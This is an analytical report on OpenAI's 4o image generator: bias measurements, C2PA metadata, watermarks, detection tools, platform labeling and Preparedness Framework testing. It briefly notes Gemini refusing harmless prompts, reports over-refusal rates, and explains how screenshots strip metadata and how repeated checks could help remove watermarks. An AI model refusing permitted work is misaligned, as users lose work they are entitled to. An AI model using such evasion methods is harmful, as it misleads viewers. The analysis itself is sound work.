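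The two figures can differ. In an extreme case, 79 of 100 prompts would always give a man and the other 21 would always give a woman. The pooled split would still be 79/21, with an entropy of 0.74, but every prompt would have an entropy of 0, so the average would also be 0.

The share of mixed prompts supports this reading. If every prompt gave a man 79% of the time, the chance of getting 20 men in a row would be 0.79²⁰, or about 0.9%, so about 99% of prompts would be mixed. In OpenAI's test, only 46% were. The other 54% gave the same gender in all 20 tries and so have an entropy of 0. For the overall average to be the reported 0.27, the mixed prompts must average about 0.59 (0.27 ÷ 0.46), which corresponds to roughly 17 images of one gender and 3 of the other.

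For race, the pooled entropy for individuals is about 0.53 and OpenAI reported 0.36, a much smaller gap than for gender. Repeated requests for the same kind of person often changed the person's race but seldom their gender. This suggests that the wording of the request largely determined gender, as it would if the generator had learned to associate nurses with women and builders with men.

The fall from 86% to 79% male is weak evidence about stereotypes, because a generator that drew every nurse as a woman and every builder as a man could still reach a 50/50 split, given the right list of jobs. The modest rise in mixed prompts, from 35% to 46%, is better evidence of progress.

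### The founding fathers test

A developer can raise all of these scores by making the generator vary the demographics of the people it draws. This is risky, as Google found in February 2024, when it turned off its Gemini chatbot's images of people three weeks after adding them. Gizmodo (2024) described the anger over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

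In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users all over the world would ask for things like football players. Google had failed to allow for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Raghavan also wrote that Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

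OpenAI tested for the first of these faults with prompts whose subjects should all share the relevant trait, such as "The founding fathers" or "A stereotypical Indian person". The people in the images matched expectations 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with the new generator. The test doesn't cover prompts that ask for a particular race or gender, which OpenAI expected the generator to follow even if the result was historically wrong.

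This result makes the other bias scores more convincing, because crude diversification would have improved those scores but worsened this one, and the new generator did better on both. OpenAI considered the test "saturated", meaning too easy to be of much further use, though 3% of results were still wrong.

The test also covers only easy historical subjects, for which a single answer is right, but many historical populations were mixed. Many American cowboys were Black or Mexican, for example, and this test wouldn't detect the error if a generator drew only white ones.

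### How solid the DALL·E 3 baseline is

An independent study roughly matches OpenAI's figure of 86% male for DALL·E 3. For *The Digital Mirror* (2025), Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala asked ChatGPT for pictures of people in a wide range of occupations in March and April 2024. Of the 311 usable images, 272 (87%) showed men. Women appeared in fewer than half of the images even for jobs in which over 90% of Finland's workers are women. When asked for students and professors in various subjects, ChatGPT produced images of men in 84 of 86 cases.

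But DALL·E 3 could also overrepresent women. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a study of how image generators depict critical-care doctors, 78.3% of DALL·E 3's images of doctors who treat adults showed women. In the United States, women made up 27.3% of senior doctors in that specialty.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 often expanded users' short requests into longer descriptions before DALL·E 3 received them, a step OpenAI introduced partly to make the images fairer and more varied. This could change an image's whole setting. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* reports on a study in which 91% of the pig farms DALL·E 3 depicted were outdoors. When the researchers suppressed the rewriting, 96% were indoors.

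A footnote in the addendum says that some prompts never led to an image, which indicates that OpenAI, too, ran DALL·E 3 behind a chat model and was therefore comparing two whole systems. This is the right comparison for ChatGPT's users, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new image generator and how much from the text that reached it. The gender table also has a small flaw. OpenAI said it had scaled all the class shares to add up to 100%, but DALL·E 3's figures for groups, 61% male and 35% female, add up to 96%.

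### Independent tests of the new generator

Outside researchers have tested the same model through the API, where OpenAI sells it as gpt-image-1. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) mainly studied Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators, but included 100 gpt-image-1 images, 20 for each of five occupations. All 100 used the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the occupation. The paper reported that 68.5% of the gpt-image-1 images showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same occupations. The 68.5% figure can't be exactly right, since 68.5% of 100 images isn't a whole number, and the results for the five occupations average 70%.

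The comparison probably makes gpt-image-1 look better than it should, because Gupta and Brown first saw which occupations Stable Diffusion stereotyped most and then chose those for the test.

Their official workforce figures for the United States also put the result in a different light:

| Occupation | Men in gpt-image-1's images | Men in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 80% | 78% |
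| Construction worker | 100% | 96% |
| Firefighter | 70% | 92% |
| Cleaner | 65% | 54% |
| Nurse | 35% | 13% |
| Average | 70% | 67% |

On average, the share of men in the images is close to their share in the real jobs. The generator overrepresented women among firefighters and men among nurses. But with only 20 images per occupation, most of these percentages could be off by about 20 points, so the table is weak evidence.

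A broader test from summer 2025 is less favourable. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 generators the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work in a different profession. An AI judge, which agreed with a human on 96.4% of a sample, decided whether each image showed a man. For GPT Image 1, as Contreras calls it, the overall figure was 66.7%, but it varied enormously with the type of job:

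| Type of profession | Men in GPT Image 1's images | Men in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 96% | 81% |
| Stereotypically female | 16% | 17% |
| Neither | 88% | 50% |

This fits the inference from the entropy figures, since the moderate overall split hides strong leanings in opposite directions. The last row is the most damaging because the generator drew a man in 22 of 25 images for professions that employ men and women about equally. GPT Image 1 came second to last on Contreras's fairness score, which is higher when the split is closer to even in all three types of job. Amazon's Nova Canvas came first, with 64% men in the stereotypically male jobs and 44% in the neutral ones, so a commercial generator could get much closer to balance.

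The largest test covers GPT Image 1.5, the next version. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 1,600 images with it, 400 for each of four phrases that mean nearly the same thing. Overall, 70.6% showed men, but the share was 99.2% for "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and only 27.5% for "someone". The pooled entropy is 0.87, while the average over the four prompts is 0.57, the same kind of gap as in the addendum. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image skewed the other way, producing women 93.7% of the time for the same phrases.

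Balestri's results for race are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. His software classified 96.9% of the people as white, compared with 67% in the addendum. The newer model may produce less varied images, but differences in method could also explain the gap. Balestri's prompts mention no occupation and all ask for a photorealistic image, he used the API without a chat model in between, and his classifier may use different criteria for "white". Running OpenAI's prompts on both versions would help settle this.

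*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested a later version, GPT Image 2, by asking it for pictures of software engineers. Images with several people showed no significant preference for men and usually included a range of skin tones. Images of one person, which can't include both a man and a woman, were less diverse. OpenAI had found the same difference between group and individual images in 2025.

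In the addendum, OpenAI promised to work on more balanced images "in the coming months", partly by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. It named entropy and the share of mixed prompts as its key measures of progress on gender. Its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 contain no results on demographic bias.

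## C2PA metadata and the internal search tool

OpenAI used two provenance measures, C2PA metadata and an internal search tool, to help people find out where images already in circulation came from. Refusals and filters work only before an image reaches the user.

### How C2PA metadata works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI started adding C2PA metadata, also known as Content Credentials, to DALL·E 3's images in early 2024 and joined the coalition's steering committee that May.

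If a user has ChatGPT make a picture of a minister at a podium, the process goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file. It can name the tool that made the picture, give the time and record any edits.
2. The software computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that depends on the file's data. Changing even one pixel gives a completely different hash. The manifest includes the hash, which ties it to this one image.
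3. OpenAI signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. A certificate links the public key to OpenAI.
4. When somebody opens the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether it should trust the certificate.

OpenAI signs the pair (S, H(M)), where S is the statements, M is the image data and H is the hash function. A viewer who receives image data M′ should accept the manifest only if the signature is genuine and H(M′) = H(M). The hashes no longer match if somebody swaps the minister's face, and the signature check fails if somebody changes the statement "made by AI" to "taken by a camera".

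OpenAI's checking software classifies an image's C2PA manifest as trusted, valid, invalid or not present, according to *Content provenance*, an OpenAI guide for developers. The software attributes an image to OpenAI only if a trusted or valid manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and records AI generation.

### How the metadata gets lost

C2PA metadata is stored in the file alongside the image data, so it's easy to copy the picture without it. A screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the screen, and it doesn't include the original file's manifest. Converting a PNG to a JPEG or resizing it changes the image data, so the hash in the old manifest no longer matches, even if the program copies the manifest to the new file. Many social media sites convert or resize pictures when users upload them.

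Most loss of C2PA metadata is accidental, and someone who wants to hide a picture's origin needs no technical skill. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) acknowledges that people can remove the metadata but argues that they can't easily fake it.

Missing metadata is therefore very weak evidence that a picture didn't come from ChatGPT. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pictures on a website came from ChatGPT, that 90 of those have lost their metadata, and that none of the other 900 has an OpenAI manifest. Then 990 pictures lack a manifest, and 90 of them came from ChatGPT. Finding no manifest lowers the chance that a picture came from ChatGPT only from 10% to 9.1%.

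The absence of signed metadata would be informative if nearly all genuine photographs carried it too. But as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, that would require cameras, editing programs and websites everywhere to write and preserve the data. OpenAI itself described adoption by browsers and platforms as increasing but "still limited" in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, a year before the new generator's launch.

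### Weaknesses in the standard

A surviving manifest is far better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested the standard and several of the programs that check it. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

A separate service can add a trusted timestamp to the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so an attacker can replace it and the checking software will not detect the change. The standard also lets a company leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left location data unprotected, and the researchers changed a photograph's location and found that one checking program still accepted the file.

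A more serious flaw is that signing keys can be stolen or misused. A photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still accepted the signature, while another company's tool rejected it. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

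These problems matter most to people who want to prove that a photograph is real. For ChatGPT's images, the question is usually whether OpenAI's signature is present, and a false date doesn't affect that. The revocation flaw could matter if somebody stole OpenAI's key. They could make genuine photographs look AI-generated, and some software might still accept the signatures after OpenAI had revoked the certificate.

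### What is known about the search tool

In its launch post, OpenAI said only that the search tool relied on "technical attributes" of the images. The company doesn't seem to have published how the tool works, its error rate or a list of who uses it for ChatGPT's images.

OpenAI's documents on Sora offer some clues about the internal search tool. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a reverse video search tool for OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigation team, and names fingerprinting as part of its approach to provenance. It also mentions research into "reverse embedding search" and an internal reverse image tool that OpenAI hoped to test with outside organisations. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that such tools could trace videos "with high accuracy" and built on "successful systems from ChatGPT image generation". *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) repeats the claim. None of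 these documents gives an accuracy figure for the search tools, so it's hard to know what "high accuracy" means.

The image tool may therefore use fingerprints, embeddings or both. A simple fingerprinting program shrinks a picture to 64 grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Unlike a C2PA hash, these 64 digits stay nearly the same in a screenshot or a compressed copy. OpenAI could save the digits for every image it generates and search them for close matches. An embedding is a longer list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Embeddings can still match a picture after larger changes, but they may also match two different pictures of the same scene.

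Either technique has to avoid accidental matches in an enormous collection. If the digits of unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, the chance that two fingerprints would differ in at most d of 64 places would be:

[C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, d)] / 2⁶⁴

For d = 8, this is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 3.6 billion. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. A search through one week's images would give about one false match on average. With d = 5, only about one search in 550 would give a false match, but the tool would miss more of the altered copies. The fingerprints of real pictures also resemble each other more than random bits do. A working system would need longer fingerprints or a second check, and OpenAI may well have both.

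A search tool of this kind has a big advantage over metadata because it can still recognise an image from a screenshot, which loses the metadata. It might also lead OpenAI to the account that made the image, if the company keeps a record linking the two. But it can find only images that OpenAI has a record of, and OpenAI hasn't said how long it keeps these records. The tool was also internal, so a journalist who suspected that a picture of a minister was fake had to ask OpenAI and wait for an answer.

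### The classifier OpenAI did publish figures for

OpenAI had been more open about an earlier tool, a classifier that estimated whether an image came from DALL·E 3. In May 2024 it invited research labs and journalism non-profits to apply for access. According to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, OpenAI had moved slowly because it had already withdrawn an AI-text classifier that wasn't accurate enough.

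In OpenAI's internal tests, the image classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3's images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images that weren't AI-generated. Compression and cropping made little difference, but some other changes did. The classifier was worse at telling AI generators apart, flagging 5–10% of images from other companies' models as DALL·E 3's.

Even with error rates that sound this low, the share of flagged pictures that come from DALL·E 3 depends on how common its images are in the material. Suppose fact-checkers scan 100,000 pictures, of which 1% come from DALL·E 3 and 5% from other generators. The assumed error rates in the table are 0.5% for non-AI pictures and 7.5% for those from other generators.

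| Origin | Pictures | Flagged as DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Other AI generators | 5,000 | 375 |
| Not AI-generated | 94,000 | 470 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,825 |

Only 980 of the 1,825 flags (54%) are right. Worse, 470 people could find that a fact-checker had called their genuine picture a fake.

The same classifier is much more useful for a single suspicious picture. A flag is 196 times as likely for a DALL·E 3 image as for a non-AI one (0.98 ÷ 0.005). If a fact-checker thinks a picture is equally likely to be a real photograph or a DALL·E 3 image, a flag raises the probability of DALL·E 3 from 50% to 99.5% (196/197).

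Readers can do this calculation because OpenAI published the error rates, but it didn't publish them for the search tool. In March 2025, when it allowed realistic pictures of politicians, OpenAI said less about how well it could trace images than it had in 2024, when it was trying to block such pictures.

### Watermarks and a public check

OpenAI has since added a signal that doesn't depend on metadata. In April 2026, it said in its card for Images 2.0 that it was adding an "imperceptible" watermark to the images. A month later, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) named SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. It isn't clear whether the April watermark was already SynthID.

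Susser and colleagues describe AI watermarks as the opposite of digital signatures, because a signature should break when somebody alters a file and a watermark should survive. A simple watermark can do this by making some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker in a secret pattern. A detector that has the pattern adds up the brightness of the pixels in the first group and subtracts the brightness of those in the second. In an unmarked picture the two sums roughly cancel out, but in a marked one the tiny changes add up.

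Suppose that the watermark changes each of N pixels by an amount a, and that the picture's own brightness varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of σ. In a simplified model, the detector's result will be about z standard deviations above what chance would give:

z = a√N / σ

With a change of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, a σ of 50 and a million pixels, z is 20, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. Cropping the picture to a tenth of its area still leaves z at about 6. At a hundredth of the area, z falls to 2, which about one in 44 unmarked pictures would reach by chance. SynthID is more sophisticated, but OpenAI likewise warns on a help page that heavy cropping or compression can make its watermarks undetectable.

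In May 2026 OpenAI also released a preview of a public tool that checks an uploaded image for C2PA metadata and SynthID. It announced that it had joined C2PA's conformance programme, which is meant to help platforms recognise and preserve its metadata. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the programme weak because it relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine their code. On 31 July OpenAI extended watermarking and the public tool to audio, and let developers run the checks through its API. By December it also offered checks on PDFs.

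Journalists can use the public tool without asking OpenAI, which fixes the worst problem with the internal one. But the public tool also lets someone who wants to remove a watermark keep altering a picture until the tool finds nothing. OpenAI forbids this and limits how many checks developers can run.

OpenAI has also become more careful about what it says a positive result means. In June 2026, it told users that if the tool found a signal, the image "was generated by OpenAI tools" and that errors were rare. By late November, its help page said only that an OpenAI tool had "likely processed" the content. ChatGPT also edits photographs, so someone who wanted to discredit a genuine picture of a politician could have ChatGPT brighten it slightly, and the result could carry OpenAI signals. The newer wording covers such edits, but a hurried reader may still take a positive result as proof that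 the scene never happened.

Pictures made before spring 2026 have no SynthID watermark, so the public tool can't recognise them if they have lost their metadata. OpenAI's help page also lists gpt-image-1, the developers' version of the March 2025 generator, among the models whose API output isn't covered, because OpenAI plans to retire them soon.

OpenAI hasn't published error rates for the image check on that page, though it does give some for its new text watermark. In tests across the EU's 24 official languages, the text detector found between 42.2% and 69.0% of watermarked passages before adjustments, at a 1% false-positive rate. OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 lists only C2PA and SynthID, not the internal search tool, though OpenAI may still use it.

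Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better for measuring a whole media system than for judging single pictures, much as health officials test sewage to track a disease. A detector that misses a known share of images can still give a good estimate of the total. Such an estimate could have shown how many of the synthetic images in the 2025 Canadian election came from ChatGPT.

### What social platforms do with the signals

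Most people never check a picture with a verification tool, so whether they learn where it came from depends largely on the site where they see it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested four large platforms on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted the 17 files with ordinary settings, except on YouTube, where they posted only the eight videos. After 24 hours they recorded which posts had an automatic AI label.

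| Platform | Posts labelled | ChatGPT image |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Labelled |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Not labelled |
| X | 7 of 17 | Labelled |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Not tested |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 posts (61%), although standard software could detect signals in 15 of the 17 files. The ChatGPT image had both C2PA metadata and SynthID, but TikTok did not label it. This is hard to explain, because TikTok names C2PA as one of its detection methods and labelled files from Gemini and Grok that carried the same kind of metadata. However, this was one picture from one account, and a second attempt might have gone differently.

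The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect the rest. This suggests that SynthID often survived where metadata didn't, and it is the best evidence in the study that OpenAI was right to add a watermark.

Pictures that people post in earnest were labelled less often than the test files. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 closely. Among posts found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes, which they defined as realistic synthetic content that could pass for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

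Labeling was probably no better when OpenAI released the generator. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by AI Forensics, a European research group, which looked at AI-generated posts in search results. About half the posts on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram had any AI label, even counting hashtags. Most of the labels came from the people who posted the images.

Labeling only some AI content may even do harm. Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels can make people more willing to believe misleading AI content that is unlabeled.

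### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

OpenAI's 2025 measures were mostly voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this visibly, but the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which may include many of the people who post such images. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content.

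California's AI Transparency Act has a similar aim. It requires large AI developers to put hidden disclosures in their images and offer a free detection tool from 2 August 2026, a date set by a 2025 amendment, AB 853. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data they find and forbids them to remove it knowingly. If platforms comply, this could fix much of what the September audit found.

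### Whether provenance could make up for looser rules

Provenance suits some of the risks that OpenAI accepted in March 2025, because a label that stays with a picture can warn people no matter what caption someone adds later. OpenAI made a similar argument in the Sora card, where it prioritized provenance because the harm from deepfakes depends heavily on context.

The 2025 measures were poorly equipped to counter deceptive images of politicians. C2PA metadata could warn people only if it survived the upload and the platform read it and showed a label that they noticed. A joke shared without any thought about metadata might get a label, but a user who wanted to deceive voters could remove the metadata by taking a screenshot. It was therefore weakest against the people most likely to abuse the new permission to depict politicians.

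OpenAI could have used a visible watermark, which viewers can see without any help from platforms. It had put a moving one on Sora's videos by default, though it let paying users download videos without it because artists found it got in their way. The addendum mentions no visible watermark for ChatGPT's images. Marking every birthday card and logo would have annoyed a lot of people, and a determined forger can crop or erase a watermark. But OpenAI could have marked only realistic pictures of public figures, the group for which it had just dropped its block. That would not have affected most users, and it would have warned far more viewers than the metadata did.

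The search tool may have been more valuable than the metadata. If a fake picture of a minister spread during an election, OpenAI could perhaps confirm within hours that ChatGPT had made it, and suspend the account responsible. By then, thousands of people might already have seen the picture, and some would never see the correction. Fear of being caught might also deter some users, but not many, because few have heard of the tool.

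Knowing where an image came from also does nothing about harms that don't depend on deception. A hateful cartoon is just as hateful with an AI label, and a pupil whose classmates send her a cruel picture of herself already knows it is fake.

DALL·E 3's images had already carried C2PA metadata for more than a year, while OpenAI was also trying to block images of public figures altogether, so the metadata was not added to offset the looser rules. Of the two measures announced in March 2025, only the internal search tool was new to ChatGPT's images, and OpenAI gave outsiders no way to judge whether it worked.

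## Instructions for weapons, and the decision not to repeat severe-risk tests

In the addendum, OpenAI warned that without safety controls, 4o image generation could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". The addendum mentions the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for severe risks, only in a footnote on the first page. OpenAI stated there that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond those it had run for GPT-4o in 2024.

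### The scores for illicit instructions

OpenAI did test its everyday safeguards in this area. It aimed to block images that give advice or instructions on weapons, violent wrongdoing or other illicit activities, such as theft. OpenAI reported these results:

| Source of examples | Number | Checks in use | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse | Unsafe | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 25 | Filters only | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
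| Human testers | 25 | Filters and chat refusals | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Synthetic | 309 | Filters only | 0.972 | 0.974 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic | 309 | Filters and chat refusals | 0.977 | 0.948 | 2.3% | 5.2% |

The 0.999 score for illicit instructions is the best safety score in the addendum, and it comes from the smallest sample. Human testers supplied 1,655 examples across the three risk areas with published scores, and only 25 (1.5%) were about illicit instructions.

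The 0.999 score also can't be a simple share of 25 examples. A single failure would need at least 667 judgements to produce it, or about 27 runs of each example, and OpenAI didn't mention any repetition. Another possibility is that a program calculated values slightly too low and cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. That would explain why 0.999 and 0.959 are both exactly 0.001 below a share that 25 examples can produce (25/25 and 24/25), and it would mean there were no unsafe images and one wrongful refusal. But it can't explain the whole table, since 0.972 isn't a simple share of 309 either (300 passes give 0.971, and 301 give 0.974).

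Twenty-five examples are too few to show that the filters work. A system that let through 11% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 25 (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). Running the same 25 requests many times would show how reliably the filters handle those requests, but not how they handle others.

The synthetic results are more informative, but they combine weapons with theft and the rest of the category, so the addendum contains no separate score for weapon schematics.

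OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 has a similar category, "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing". Forbidden images reached the user on 2.45% of hostile prompts with Images 2.0, compared with 2.86% and 3.27% with the new models, Sunburst and Flare. This is the only one of the nine categories in which both new models had a higher rate than the old one. But the percentages are consistent with six, seven and eight failures on 245 prompts, and OpenAI noted that such small regressions were not statistically significant.

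### What the framework required in March 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the version in force at launch. It covered catastrophic risks, those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI tracked four of these risks and rated each as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place.

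OpenAI had published GPT-4o's ratings in August 2024:

| Risk | Rating before safeguards | Kind of output tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Text |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low | Text |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Text and voice |
| Model autonomy (acting without human direction) | Low | Text |

For the biological rating, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions relevant to creating a biological threat, randomly assigning them help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI reported no severe-risk tests of the images GPT-4o could produce.

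Under the framework, OpenAI was to repeat its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", for example when there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or when effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods.

Whether the image launch met this condition is debatable. OpenAI described the generator as "significantly more capable" than DALL·E and wrote that it could create risks "in ways that previous models could not", which sounds like a non-trivial change. But a version of GPT-4o could already produce images when red teamers tested it in 2024, so OpenAI could argue that it was releasing an existing ability, though the generator may well have improved before the launch. The footnote gives no reasoning, so we don't know whether OpenAI reasoned this way.

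When OpenAI planned its red teaming of DALL·E 3, its older image model, in 2023, it put "Biological, chemical, and weapon related risks" first on its list.

### Persuasion and pictures of real people

Of the four tracked risks, persuasion is the most clearly connected to the rules OpenAI was loosening. OpenAI defined it as the risk of model-generated content convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, and included "static" content. A realistic picture of a politician taking a bribe fits that definition. The rating levels, however, compare a model's output with articles, conversations and the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and don't mention pictures.

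GPT-4o's borderline medium rating was based on its text output. OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, just enough to cross the threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

OpenAI also ran a study of GPT-4o's voice with over 3,800 participants in US states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and its conversations did so 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk. It reported no equivalent study when it gave the same model the ability to generate images.

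In December 2024, three months before the image launch, OpenAI treated persuasion as the main severe risk of its video generator, Sora. It wrote that Sora's videos could pose a risk through "impersonation, misinformation, or social engineering", and it listed safeguards, including measures to prevent videos of well-known public figures. In March 2025, it dropped its block on public figures for ChatGPT's images while still relying on that safeguard for Sora. This wasn't necessarily inconsistent, because still pictures are probably less persuasive than video. But OpenAI published no measurement of how the change affected persuasion risk.

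### How OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category on 15 April 2025, three weeks after the launch, when it replaced the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, though it didn't go through them one by one.

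According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its work on C2PA and on state laws about the provenance of AI content.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because most deceptive pictures do limited damage, some of which people can correct. Wu and colleagues describe a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023, which coincided with a brief fall in share prices. Officials denied the explosion. Incidents like this are serious, but far less severe than thousands of deaths.

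However, the definition of severity leaves out harms such as a stolen election, which may kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost. In 2023, OpenAI said that a model with a high persuasion rating "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". Investigations of misuse also begin only after the misuse has started, whereas the old framework required a test before release. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that critics, including former employees, questioned whether OpenAI was retreating from its safety commitments.

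The new framework is clearer about launches like this one in one respect, because it lists "significant new features" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, if they make the earlier assessment "no longer reasonably applicable". The release must also have a plausible chance of reaching one of the danger thresholds. Native image generation was surely a significant new feature. But the new framework no longer includes persuasion, and GPT-4o was rated low on the remaining risks, so OpenAI could probably still have skipped the tests.

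### The biological and cyber tests of 2026

OpenAI tested an image generator for severe risks before it released Images 2.0 in April 2026. The company wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to examine the results. The expert found that, in "limited cases", the images were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks.

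OpenAI then set its safeguards as if Images 2.0 had High capability in biology, the level at which the 2025 framework requires strong protections before release. It adapted its biological safety policy to images and had its safety monitor apply that policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. Other AI models and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts responsible.

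This was a cautious response to incomplete evidence. To reach the High threshold, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021, including textbooks and search engines. Even if an expert confirms that a diagram is accurate, a novice might have found an equally good one elsewhere. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts or worrying images. It tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind, but reported only that the monitor's accuracy was comparable to that of its text safeguards.

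OpenAI did no cyber test in April, on the grounds that image models can't create and run code. It apparently reconsidered by September, when it tested Images 2.5 for both biological and cyber risks. This time it adapted tests designed for language models. It had the generator draw an image containing its written reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards anyway.

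The results don't show that Images 2.5 is less dangerous than Images 2.0, because the tests measured different things. The April test required useful pictures, while the September test was closer to a written exam. A generator could fail an exam on how engines work and still draw an accurate cutaway of one, because it had learned from many such drawings. It could also fail by garbling a correct answer when writing it into the picture. Running both tests on both versions would have been much more informative.

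### Forged receipts and other documents

A fake receipt submitted with an expense claim helps someone commit fraud, but it contains no instructions, violence or famous faces. The addendum's category for illicit activities covered images with "advice or instructions", so it isn't clear that a forged receipt would have counted as a violation. The addendum has no separate score for forgery, even though OpenAI was advertising readable text, which forged documents need, as one of the generator's main strengths.

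Wu and colleagues collected evidence that generated documents can look convincing. In April 2026, Chinese news outlets examined a fake poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company was dissolving. Reporters also tested whether they could change the portraits, names and dates on identity documents by chatting with an image generator. Such tests show that forgery is possible, but not how common it is or which generators criminals use. By one company's count, digital forgeries made up 57.46% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024. That was before 4o image generation existed, and the figure includes forgeries made with ordinary editing software.

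The most direct evidence about GPT-4o's own images comes from medicine. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17 radiologists looked at real and synthetic X-rays, including some made with GPT-4o. Before the researchers revealed the study's purpose, 41% of the radiologists noticed that GPT-4o's images were AI-generated. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. An insurance clerk would probably do worse, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could use such an X-ray to commit fraud.

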